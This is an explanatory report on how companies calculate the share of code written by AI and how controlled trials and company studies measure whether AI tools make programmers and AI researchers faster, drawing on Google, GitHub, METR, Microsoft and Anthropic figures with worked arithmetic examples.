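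AI's reported share of code is lower outside the large technology companies. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. According to EconoTimes, respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That definition is broader than Google's, so the gap with Google would probably be wider if both used the same one. Part of the gap is due to timing, because Google's share was only about 50% that autumn. The survey also relies on people's impressions of their own work, while Google presumably has logs.

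## How a percentage of AI-written code is calculated

An AI code share is a fraction. If A is the amount of AI-generated code and H is the amount of human-written code, the share is

s = A / (A + H)

AI wrote 250 of the online shop's 1,000 merged lines, so the AI share is 250 / (250 + 750), or 25%. Calculating the share requires first deciding what to count in A and in H, and companies seldom publish those decisions.

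### What to count, and when

The unit matters most for small edits. When the shop's engineer typed `code = code.` and accepted `strip()`, she supplied 12 characters and the completion tool supplied seven. The AI share of that line is 7/19 by characters, a little over a third. It is either 0% or 100% by lines, depending on how the company classifies lines of mixed origin. If the company counts changes, this repair has the same weight as a new gift card system. If it counts tasks, it has to decide whether AI "did" a task in which the engineer found the fault herself.

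The share also depends on when the company counts the lines. Suppose a tool suggests 300 lines. The engineer accepts 100 of them, later deletes 60 of those, and types 20 lines of her own. AI supplied 94% of the lines if the company counts everything the tool suggested (300 of 320), 83% if it counts what she accepted (100 of 120), and 67% if it counts what she merged (40 of 60). If she also renamed a variable in ten of the remaining AI lines, the company could count those lines as AI-written, count them as human-written, or divide them by characters.

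Some code doesn't fit well into either category, human-written or AI-written. An engineer who moves 500 old lines into a new file adds 500 lines to that file, though neither she nor a model wrote them this month. Software that follows fixed rules also generates code, and did so long before language models existed. A company that counted such code as AI-generated would report a higher percentage without using AI any more than before.

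It is harder to decide whether to count boilerplate, the routine code that every program of a certain type needs, because somebody or something has to write it. AI is good at writing boilerplate, so including it tends to raise AI's share. If AI wrote 250 of 1,000 lines that needed some thought and all of another 1,000 lines of boilerplate, its share would be 62.5% with the boilerplate and 25% without. Including throwaway scripts and experiments also raises the share when engineers leave them to AI more readily than the code that customers use.

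### Google's formula from 2024

Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, published a formula in June 2024. The two engineers worked on Google's internal programming tools, and they divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by those same characters plus the ones that engineers typed by hand:

s = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

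The result was 50%, meaning that Google's engineers accepted as many characters from code completion as they typed. Engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions they saw, and the ones they rejected didn't count toward either total. A suggestion counted as seen only if it stayed on the screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer wasn't typing.

The formula counts characters that engineers type or accept from AI, even if they delete them a minute later, but it leaves out text they copy and paste. Google had a feature that used AI to adapt pasted code to its surroundings, which accounted for about 2% of code by the same formula. If an engineer pasted 500 characters and accepted 10 characters of AI adjustments without typing anything, the AI share for that edit would be 100%.

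The rule also missed code copied from chatbots, a common way of using them. According to a timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, between 2023 and 2025 the company's staff had chatbots generate short pieces of code and copied the output into their text editors. Google's formula would exclude that output as pasted text, even though AI wrote all of it.

Four months after the engineers reported 50%, Pichai told investors that AI generated "more than 25%" of Google's new code, and the following April he put the share at "well over 30%". He was almost certainly using a different count, because he would be unlikely to say "more than 25%" if his own count showed 50%. Combining the engineers' figure with the executives' would make it look as if Google's AI share halved during the summer of 2024 and took a year to recover.

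Pasted and deleted text could account for the gap. If engineers accept 100 characters from AI and type another 100, the published formula gives 50%. If they then delete half of the AI's characters and paste in 50 from elsewhere before submitting the code, AI supplied 50 of the 200 submitted characters, or 25%. Google hasn't said whether anything like this happened. Pichai's figure may also include code that engineers wrote outside the tools that Chandra and Tabachnyk's team measured.

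A percentage like this can rise even if the AI gets no better at programming. Chandra and Tabachnyk list four reasons the AI can miss a chance to help: the model isn't confident enough, it responds too late, its prediction is poor, or the engineer doesn't notice the suggestion. Their team worked on all four. A faster server or a more visible suggestion would have raised the 50%, just as a better model would. The team could also have shown more suggestions, but engineers have to stop and read each one, so it set targets for the acceptance rate to limit these interruptions.

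Coding agents don't fit the 2024 formula well, because nobody accepts their suggestions one at a time. If Google treats an agent's merged change as one large accepted suggestion, even lines the agent only moved from one file to another count as AI-written. If Google treats the moved lines as pasted text, they are left out. Google didn't define its measure when it announced the 75% figure (Particle.news, *Google Says AI Now Generates 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

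### How 75%, 10% and 100% can describe the same code

Suppose the shop's engineers merge ten changes in a week, each 100 lines long. For nine of them, an engineer steers the AI, asking for pieces of code and rejecting some, and types the remaining lines by hand. AI writes 72 lines of each of these changes. An agent writes the tenth by itself after someone gives it a task. AI has written 9 × 72 + 100 = 748 of the 1,000 lines.

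| What the shop counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that AI generated | 748 of 1,000 | about 75% |
| Changes that an agent wrote by itself | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Changes in which AI was involved | 10 of 10 | 100% |

All three percentages are correct. The shop could truthfully announce that AI writes 75% of its code, but a listener might think that agents did three-quarters of the jobs alone, when they did only one in ten alone.

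One of the percentages can also change while another stays the same. If the agent's change were 1,000 lines long instead of 100, which could happen with a single long file, AI would have written 1,648 of 1,900 lines, or 87%, but the agent's share of changes would still be 10%.

Google has published figures close to the first two rows. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI writes more than 75% of production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. But autonomous agents directly generated only 11.9% of changes in September, up from 7.5% in April, when Pichai wrote of "fully autonomous digital task forces".

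If both September figures cover the same code, AI's share of lines is exactly 75%, and agents' changes are as long as the others, then AI wrote (75 − 11.9) / (100 − 11.9), or about 72%, of the lines in changes that agents did not generate directly. If agents' changes are three times as long as the others, that share falls to about 65%. By both of these rough estimates, most of the AI-written code arrived in changes that a person had a larger part in making.

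Much of that code may still have come from agents. If an engineer spends an hour directing Jetski, corrects it twice, and submits the result, they have used an agent heavily, but Google presumably doesn't count the change as generated directly by an autonomous agent. The 11.9% is therefore a better guide to how much work agents do alone than to how much engineers use them. It grew by more than half in five months, so it may not stay low for long. For now it is consistent with a heading in the same report that "humans remain involved" as parts of AI research become automated.

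### What a rising share shows about the amount of code

Google's rise from 25% to 75% came without a total, but the formula ties the total to what people wrote. Because H is the part that AI did not write, the total equals H / (1 − s). The human part of new code fell from three-quarters to one-quarter, so the total must have changed by three times whatever factor H changed by. These three histories fit the published percentages equally well:

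| What happened to human output | Human lines | AI lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed the same | 100, then 100 | 33, then 300 | 133, then 400 |
| It fell by half | 200, then 100 | 67, then 300 | 267, then 400 |
| It fell by two-thirds | 300, then 100 | 100, then 300 | 400, then 400 |

In the top row, AI adds to what engineers write, while in the bottom row it only replaces typing. The engineers may have spent the time they saved on design or review, or may not have used it productively, so the percentage doesn't show whether AI made them more productive.

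The share of lines that AI writes does not by itself show a gain in productivity, although The Next Web called it "a productivity claim". In the bottom row, AI's share triples and output does not change. Even the extra lines in the top row may not be extra output, because an agent can use 300 lines for a feature that an engineer would have written in 100.

Companies that publish totals give a better idea of what happened. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month. It then reviewed its quality controls and altered how it tests code, monitors running software, chooses which work to run first and prepares to undo bad changes. A company in the bottom row would have had less reason to do this. However, the number of changes also rises if agents split one job into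 several changes.

GitHub has published enough to estimate a total for its whole platform. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. The September share came to 110 million pull requests, roughly six times as many as in March.

Dividing 110 million by six gives about 18 million agent-drafted pull requests in March. If those were 17% of the total, there were about 108 million pull requests that month, 90 million of them not drafted by agents. If September's share was just over 40%, the total was about 275 million, and 165 million were not drafted by agents. Pull requests not drafted by agents therefore also seem to have increased, by as much as 80%. Even if September's share was 50%, they would have increased by about a fifth.

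This history differs from all three rows in the table because the part outside the AI count grew along with the part inside it. That growth doesn't show that people wrote more code by hand, since a change written with completion or chat, but without an agent's draft, would be in the larger group. GitHub also gains new users, so its totals can't show whether the average programmer submitted more.

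### Whether adoption targets inflate the numbers

According to The Next Web, machine learning engineer Han-Chung Lee has argued that people should distrust rosy internal numbers about AI and productivity because companies typically produce them to meet adoption targets, which nobody outside can audit. His argument applies even more directly to AI code shares, because the share is sometimes the target itself. Meta, for example, had a 75% target for mid-2026, which applied to select teams according to AIxploria's *75% of Google's New Code Is Now AI-Generated*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Google is pushing to spread AI tools beyond engineering and has in some cases tied their use to performance reviews.

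Under this formula, an engineer can easily meet such a target. Say she merges 1,000 lines in a quarter, 700 of them from AI, and her team's target is 75%. She asks an agent for another 200 lines of tests that the shop doesn't need. AI has now written 900 of 1,200 lines, exactly 75%, and the checkout works as it did before. She could also give the agent small fixes that she would have finished faster herself. Her manager could raise the percentage more simply by counting every line in any change where she used AI.

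Defenders of the figures can reply that large companies don't have to ask engineers how much AI they use. Chandra and Tabachnyk describe detailed logs of Google engineers' edits, copying and pasting, builds, code reviews and submissions. An engineer answering a survey might misremember, or exaggerate to impress her manager, but neither would change the logs. In this respect, Google's 75% is likely to be more reliable than the 42% that EconoTimes took from Sonar's survey.

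The reply addresses false reporting but not padding. An agent really did write the 200 needless lines, so an accurate log will include them. Even with accurate logs, a company that wants a high number can choose a generous formula. Outsiders can't check for padding or see which formula was used, so the auditing part of Lee's objection still holds.

Logs can also miss AI code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, citing Business Insider, reports that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code. If Google measured only its own tools, it could omit that code or count it as human-written. Code pasted from a chatbot creates the same problem.

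Targets therefore give little reason to think that Google invented its number, but more reason to doubt that it reflects how useful engineers find AI. A company could test whether targets inflate the share of AI-written code by comparing teams that have a target with similar teams that don't. If the share is much higher on the teams with a target, but both groups release the same features at the same speed, the target has mostly produced extra AI code.

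### Estimating the share from public code

People outside Google can't see its codebase, but they can study public code on GitHub. One method is to check which account or tool opened each pull request. This is most reliable when an agent works under its own name. It misses code written with completion or chat, and it can miss an agent that runs on an engineer's computer and submits work through the engineer's account. Researchers can recover some of those cases from traces such as a file of instructions for an agent or a line in the project's history that credits one.

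GitHub counts the pull requests that agents draft. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes a change that reaches the review queue "untouched by human hands" and calls this the default way of writing software on the platform. But the agents' 40 percent share is not yet a majority, and the count doesn't measure how much of the merged code agents wrote, because an engineer may change a draft substantially before merging it.

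Many drafts may never reach a codebase. GitHub logged 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 30, or about 108 million a month, according to EconoTimes. Agents drafted slightly more than that monthly average in September alone. September was much busier than the average month, so the comparison doesn't show how many drafts people rejected, but it is a reason not to treat 40% as the AI share of merged code. Different definitions probably also explain part of the gap between GitHub's 40% and Google DeepMind's 11.9% for the same month, because a change that an agent drafts and an engineer then works on would count toward the first figure and perhaps not the second.

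When an AI tool leaves no record, researchers can examine the code itself with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. They can train it on human-written functions from before AI tools became common and on functions that AI models wrote to do the same jobs. The classifier learns differences in naming, layout and comments, then labels new functions as AI-written or not.

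It will mislabel some of them, so the proportion it labels as AI-written isn't yet an estimate of the share. Let t be the proportion of AI-written functions that it correctly labels, and p the proportion of human-written functions that it wrongly labels as AI. If the true share is s, the proportion with an AI label is

f = s × t + (1 − s) × p

and rearranging gives

s = (f − p) / (t − p)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, and labels 30% of a large sample as AI-written. The estimated share is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 29%. If the classifier catches only 70% of AI-written functions because a newer model writes in a different style, the same 30% implies a true share of about 38%. If it still catches 90% but wrongly flags 15% of human-written functions because people have picked up habits from AI tools, the implied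 share is 20%.

Researchers therefore have to keep testing the classifier on code from new models and on recent code written by people. Recent human code is hard to find because code that looks human may have come from a completion tool, and code from before 2021 is reliably human but out of date. Edited code is also a problem, because a classifier that can only label a function "AI" or "human" will be partly wrong if an engineer has rewritten half of what the AI generated.

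One advantage of this method over company figures is that researchers can publish their rule and apply it to everyone's code. But it can't verify Google's 75%, because GitHub users range from students to large companies and choose what to make public, whereas Google's engineers work mostly in a private codebase with tools built for it. Both figures could be right even if a classifier found a much lower share on GitHub in the same month.

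## Controlled experiments on whether AI makes programmers faster

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure the rest of an engineer's job, so AI can write three-quarters of her code and still save her only a few hours a week. To find out whether AI makes her faster, researchers have to time the work with and without it.

### How much time there is to save

Suppose the engineer at the online shop works 40 hours a week and spends 30% of that time, or 12 hours, writing code. If AI removes three-quarters of her coding time, she spends 3 hours on code and 28 on everything else. The same work now takes 31 hours instead of 40, so her output per hour rises by a factor of 40 / 31, or about 1.29. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 28 hours would remain, and the factor would be 40 / 28, or about 1.43.

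The gain shrinks if AI's code takes longer to check. If the programmer spends four extra hours reading and correcting it, her week goes back up to 35 hours, and nine extra hours bring it back to 40. Coding agents can increase the gain because she doesn't have to watch them. If she does other work while an agent writes the code, the week's work takes only 28 hours of her attention. Several agents running at once might also take over some of her testing and debugging.

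| What AI does to the 40-hour week | Her hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Removes three-quarters of the coding time | 31 | 1.29 times |
| The same, with 4 extra hours of review | 35 | 1.14 times |
| The same, with 9 extra hours of review | 40 | no change |
| Writes the code while she does other work | 28 | 1.43 times |
| The same, and parallel agents take over 8 hours of testing and debugging | 20 | 2 times |

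This arithmetic assumes that she always needs the same mix of code and other work. If code becomes cheap, she may be able to choose projects that need more code and fewer meetings. In a July note, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used a formula that allows for this:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here U is the overall gain, β is coding's share of her time before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and σ is how easily she can substitute code for other work. With β = 0.3 and g = 4, a σ of zero (no substitution) gives the same 1.29 as before, while a σ of 2 gives 1.9. METR wrote that it did not know the right value of σ for AI research and tried a range. So even a perfect measurement of how much faster AI makes coding would leave the overall gain quite uncertain.

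### Google's trial in 2024

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers let chance decide who uses AI. Other differences between the groups then tend to even out, so the researchers can attribute a large enough gap in the results to AI. Without randomization, comparing heavy AI users with other engineers would be misleading, because the heavy users may have been faster to begin with or may have work that suits AI. A trial's conclusion applies to the people, tasks and tools in that trial.

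In June and July 2024, Google gave 96 of its engineers the same task and let half of them use AI (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). The task was to turn an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines into a service that recorded messages from an imaginary product. The engineers were done when all the tests passed.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority and for how many hours a day each engineer usually codes, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted estimate was not statistically significant, although the unadjusted difference was.

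AI supplied half of the characters that Google's engineers typed or accepted, according to the formula they published that same June. A large AI share of code therefore accompanied a much smaller time saving, as the arithmetic would suggest, although the trial covered only one task.

Paradis and colleagues modeled their trial on an earlier one, which had found a 56% gain among freelancers using GitHub's Copilot. The freelancers wrote a very basic web server, which resembles a lot of the code that models learn from. Google's task was closer to real work, but it came with clear instructions and no colleague reviewed the result. The researchers also acknowledged the risk of bias in evaluating their own team's tools. Those tools completed code, adapted pasted code, and edited code from plain-language requests. None was a coding agent, so Google's trial has little bearing on how its engineers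 work in 2026.

### METR's trial with the tools of early 2025

METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), used real work by 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

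Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, most of them up to two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. One task was to fix a tool for splitting text into sentences, which treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

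The developers recorded their screens, submitted their changes for the project's normal review and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on reviewers' requests. METR paid them $150 an hour. When the researchers allowed AI, most developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with chat and an agent.

The developers in the trial finished 246 tasks, and the tasks where they could use AI took 19% longer than those where they could not. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, so the trial is better evidence that AI did not help these developers than of exactly how much it slowed them down.

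The 44% of developers who had tried Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so inexperience with AI doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Developers could ignore AI on tasks where it was allowed, and did so in about a sixth of the recordings that the researchers checked, so the 19% measures the effect of being allowed to use AI.

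Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They knew their code extremely well, and slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the models lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial had 16 developers, too few to establish how much each factor mattered.

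Familiarity with the code may explain much of the difference from Google's result, because Google's engineers had never seen the code they were editing. Programmers who wrote the code themselves have less need for an assistant that can explain it. Becker and colleagues said that AI might well speed up new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

The result is also out of date. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent in the trial had limited abilities and that developers used it interactively instead of leaving it to work alone. The trial also took place months before the models that Karpathy and Cherny credited for their change of habits in late 2025, so it is a mistake to cite the 19% as a finding about current agents.

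### The gap between felt and measured speed

The developers' own estimates from the 2025 trial may have held up better. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed the cut had been 20%. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI allowed, 0.59 without), but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

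The screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, or doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said working with AI took less effort. An hour of waiting and checking may feel shorter than an hour of concentrated typing, though Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

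Measuring output in lines of code would also have hidden the slowdown. When AI was allowed, developers produced 47% more lines per hour they had expected a task to take. Since the tasks took 19% longer, they produced roughly 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47 / 1.19).

People now report much larger gains. Respondents to a survey published in May (METR, 2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and thought the highest estimates were probably exaggerated.

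Value and speed can also differ for good reasons. With an agent, the shop's engineer might spend an hour building a page of sales charts that would have taken her three days by hand. But she would never have spent that long on it, so the page may add little to the value of her week.

### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the trial's data did not reliably show how much AI was helping, mainly because more developers were refusing to work without AI.

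The design was the same, with a coin flip for each task. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they provided more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases, some smaller and newer than before. According to METR, the results were:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
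| Ten who returned | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The ten programmers who returned had been slower with AI before and were probably faster with it this time, but both new confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR believes the true savings were larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

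Suppose the shop's engineer has ten jobs. Seven take two hours each with or without AI, and the other three take ten hours each by hand but two with an agent. The ten jobs would take 44 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of more than half. If she keeps the three long jobs out of the trial because the coin flip might make her do them by hand, the researchers will measure only the seven jobs on which AI saves no time.

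Some developers also declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and these were probably the ones who expected most from it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to join. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, the measured average time without AI was too short.

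This argument for a hidden gain depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt that they do. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, tried to test how much selection could matter. It put the overall speedup at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. By choosing assumptions that favored AI, the analyst could reach about 20%. A 20% speedup would be a real gain, but much smaller than the tenfold difference described by the developer with the 20-hour jobs.

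Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on an unrelated one while the agent was busy. If the agent ran for 90 minutes and the developer gave it ten minutes of attention, the developer could report either number, and the choice could reverse the result.

METR considered several replacements for the design. It could run shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. It could assign each developer to work only with or only without AI, which would stop them from picking tasks but would probably drive away even more of the AI enthusiasts. It could go back to giving everyone the same task, as Google had. METR was also studying 5,305 Claude Code session records from its own technical staff to find an upper limit on the time agents could have saved.

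### Studies of coding agents in 2026

Few engineers will now give up AI, so much of the recent evidence comes from quasi-experiments. In these studies, people or companies choose when to adopt AI, and researchers use statistics to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Quasi-experiments can cover far more people than a trial, but the reasons for adopting a tool may also affect the results.

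Microsoft gave its engineers two agents that run in a terminal, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, and use rose sharply in January 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied active engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5. The researchers used 15 months of earlier records to model how these engineers' merged pull requests rose and fell with those of colleagues who never used the agents. They then predicted how many pull requests the adopters would have merged by the end of April without the agents.

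The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months. As a check, the researchers applied the same method as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found a change close to zero. Everyone in the study already had completion, chat and an agent inside their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools.

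The check makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but they could still have started busier projects in January. The same engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in weeks when they didn't, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the agents caused the increase, because people may use agents most in weeks full of small, easy tasks. They also note that Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and that counting pull requests makes people who submit many small ones look more productive.

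Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work beyond the pull request, using records from 718 companies up to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. This method assumes that the companies would otherwise have changed in similar ways. After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%.

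The researchers found small increases in the number of tasks and projects that companies marked as complete in their tracking software, but these could have been due to chance. Their estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain.

They traced the loss to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. The shop also spent extra time on review, but here the effect appeared across whole companies. A trial like Google's could not have detected it because timing ended when the tests passed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, cites similar figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Across 22,000 developers, review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual output.

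The Microsoft and Harvard results are compatible. Both studies found that agents increased pull requests by about a quarter, but only the Harvard study measured what happened to those pull requests. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, similarly found that effects across the wider research are often positive but depend on what researchers measure. Company averages also hide large individual gains, because a company counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tool.

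Speed measures can also miss later delays. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved programmers' productivity but harmed their understanding. An engineer who never fully understood the code may take longer to repair it six months later, after the experiment has ended.

In November 2026 METR tried out one of its replacement designs in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants all had to speed up the same script for training an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours, and METR counted only the time they were actively working, which avoids the confusion over parallel agents. Because the task was fixed and both groups used AI, nobody had a reason to hold back favorite tasks or refuse to work without AI.

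People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, on which an agent can easily measure its own progress by rerunning the script. It can't show how much faster either group was than people working by hand, because everyone in it used one of the two models.

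## What Google and Anthropic measured inside their own labs

An AI company can also look for a speedup by comparing its recent work with its past work. Google has done this for particular jobs, mainly large code migrations. Google and Anthropic have also tried to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research as a whole. This is harder to measure but matters more, because a lab that improves its models faster also gets better tools for building the next ones.

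### Code migrations at Google

A code migration replaces something that a codebase uses in many places, such as an old format for dates. Each edit may be simple, but there can be thousands of them, and the software has to keep working throughout. Pichai said in April 2026 that agents and engineers working together had completed one migration six times faster than engineers working alone a year earlier.

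He didn't say how large the migration was or how Google arrived at six. Companies don't do the same migration twice, so the time for engineers working alone must be an estimate, perhaps based on an earlier project. He also didn't say whether he meant calendar days or engineers' working hours. If agents kept going overnight, a 60-day job could take 10 days without saving close to five-sixths of the engineers' effort. He chose this one example for an announcement, so it was probably among the company's best results.

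Google's engineers had published more about their earlier migrations. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) described moving ID numbers from 32 bits to 64. An ordinary 32-bit number can't go above about 2.1 billion, so software that has to number more items than that needs a larger format. At the online shop, switching order numbers to 64 bits would mean finding every place where the website, the phone app and the tests handle an order number. Google's system searched for places like these, had a language model edit them, and built and tested the result before engineers reviewed it.

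Three developers used the system for 39 migrations over 12 months. They submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, and the model generated about 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. The three developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand. That estimate is less reliable than the edit counts, because the randomized trials showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

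In another project, Google's engineers used AI to move old tests to a newer version of a testing library. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project covered 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines in three months, and that engineers merged about 87% of the AI's code unchanged. This is good evidence that AI can do this kind of work, but it doesn't show how long engineers would have taken without AI.

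These projects make Pichai's comparison less impressive. By April 2025, Google's engineers were already using AI for large migrations, so "engineers alone" was no longer the company's best method. Suppose a migration takes 60 days by hand, 30 days with early-2025 tools, and 10 days with agents. The agents are six times as fast as people working by hand but three times as fast as the previous year's practice, which would still be a large improvement. But migrations suit AI unusually well, because the edits are repetitive and tests can check that the program still behaves the same way.

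### The 10% gain in engineering velocity

Pichai's estimate for Google's engineering as a whole was much smaller. He told Lex Fridman in June 2025 that AI had raised engineering velocity by about 10%. That figure was an average over all engineers and kinds of work, including the many jobs where AI helped little.

If the shop's engineer became 10% faster, she would finish 40 hours of work in about 36.4 hours. If the 3.6 hours saved all came from the 12 hours a week she spends writing code, her coding time would fall by 30%. A company can also get very large gains on migrations but small gains overall, because most engineers seldom do them. If migrations took up a tenth of everyone's time and AI halved that, total working time would fall by only 5%.

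Pichai didn't explain how Google had calculated the 10%. Velocity could mean hours saved, changes merged or projects finished, and the company-level studies of 2026 found that these can change very differently. The estimate also predates the coding agents of late 2025. In October 2026 he reported a 30% rise in code submissions, but that figure counted submissions over the four weeks after one model arrived, so it doesn't update the earlier estimate.

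### Google DeepMind's finding on AI research

Writing code is only one part of building a better AI model. Researchers also decide which ideas to try, run experiments on expensive chips and work out what the results mean. AI R&D acceleration is how much faster this whole process goes because AI does part of the work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google accepted that some components were becoming automated, but concluded that this had not yet significantly sped up the whole process, from an idea to a finished model.

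Google tracked its models' progress on a General Capability Index, a single scale for their overall ability. Such a scale is useful because individual benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, can't measure further improvement once models score close to 100% on them.

There are several ways to combine benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public scale run by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

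score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model one point better scores 73%. A model four points better scores 98%, so further improvement barely raises its score. Researchers then need a harder benchmark, which they can place on the same scale as long as some models have been tested on both. Google's index may use a different formula, but any index of this kind depends on which benchmarks it includes.

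On Google's index, capabilities had grown at a nearly constant rate since late 2024, and Argon scored above that trend. Google did not credit automation for this, which was reasonable because a larger training run or better data can also put one model above the trend. If automation were speeding up research, later models should rise further and further above it.

But steady growth doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. Improvements may become harder to find as models get better. In that case, a lab might need more help from AI each year to keep up its usual pace. Its index would then rise in a straight line, even though progress would have slowed without AI.

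### From eight times the code to faster research at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also said it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad code.

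In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how an eightfold increase in code would affect research. He assumed that each line was as good as the lines people wrote before 2025, and no more verbose. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

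The result depends heavily on how much of the job was coding and how much of the extra code is useful. In the simplest version of METR's formula, where σ is 1, researchers keep spending the same share of their time on code, and the overall gain is the increase in useful code raised to the power of that share. If half of the new code isn't useful, useful code increases fourfold instead of eightfold.

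| Coding's share of the job | Gain with 8 times the useful code | Gain with 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 2 times |

Even if Kwa was right about researchers' output, models might not improve twice as fast, because researchers with twice as many ideas still have to share the same chips to test them. Finding out whether faster coding was producing better models required examining the models themselves.

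### METR's assessment of Anthropic

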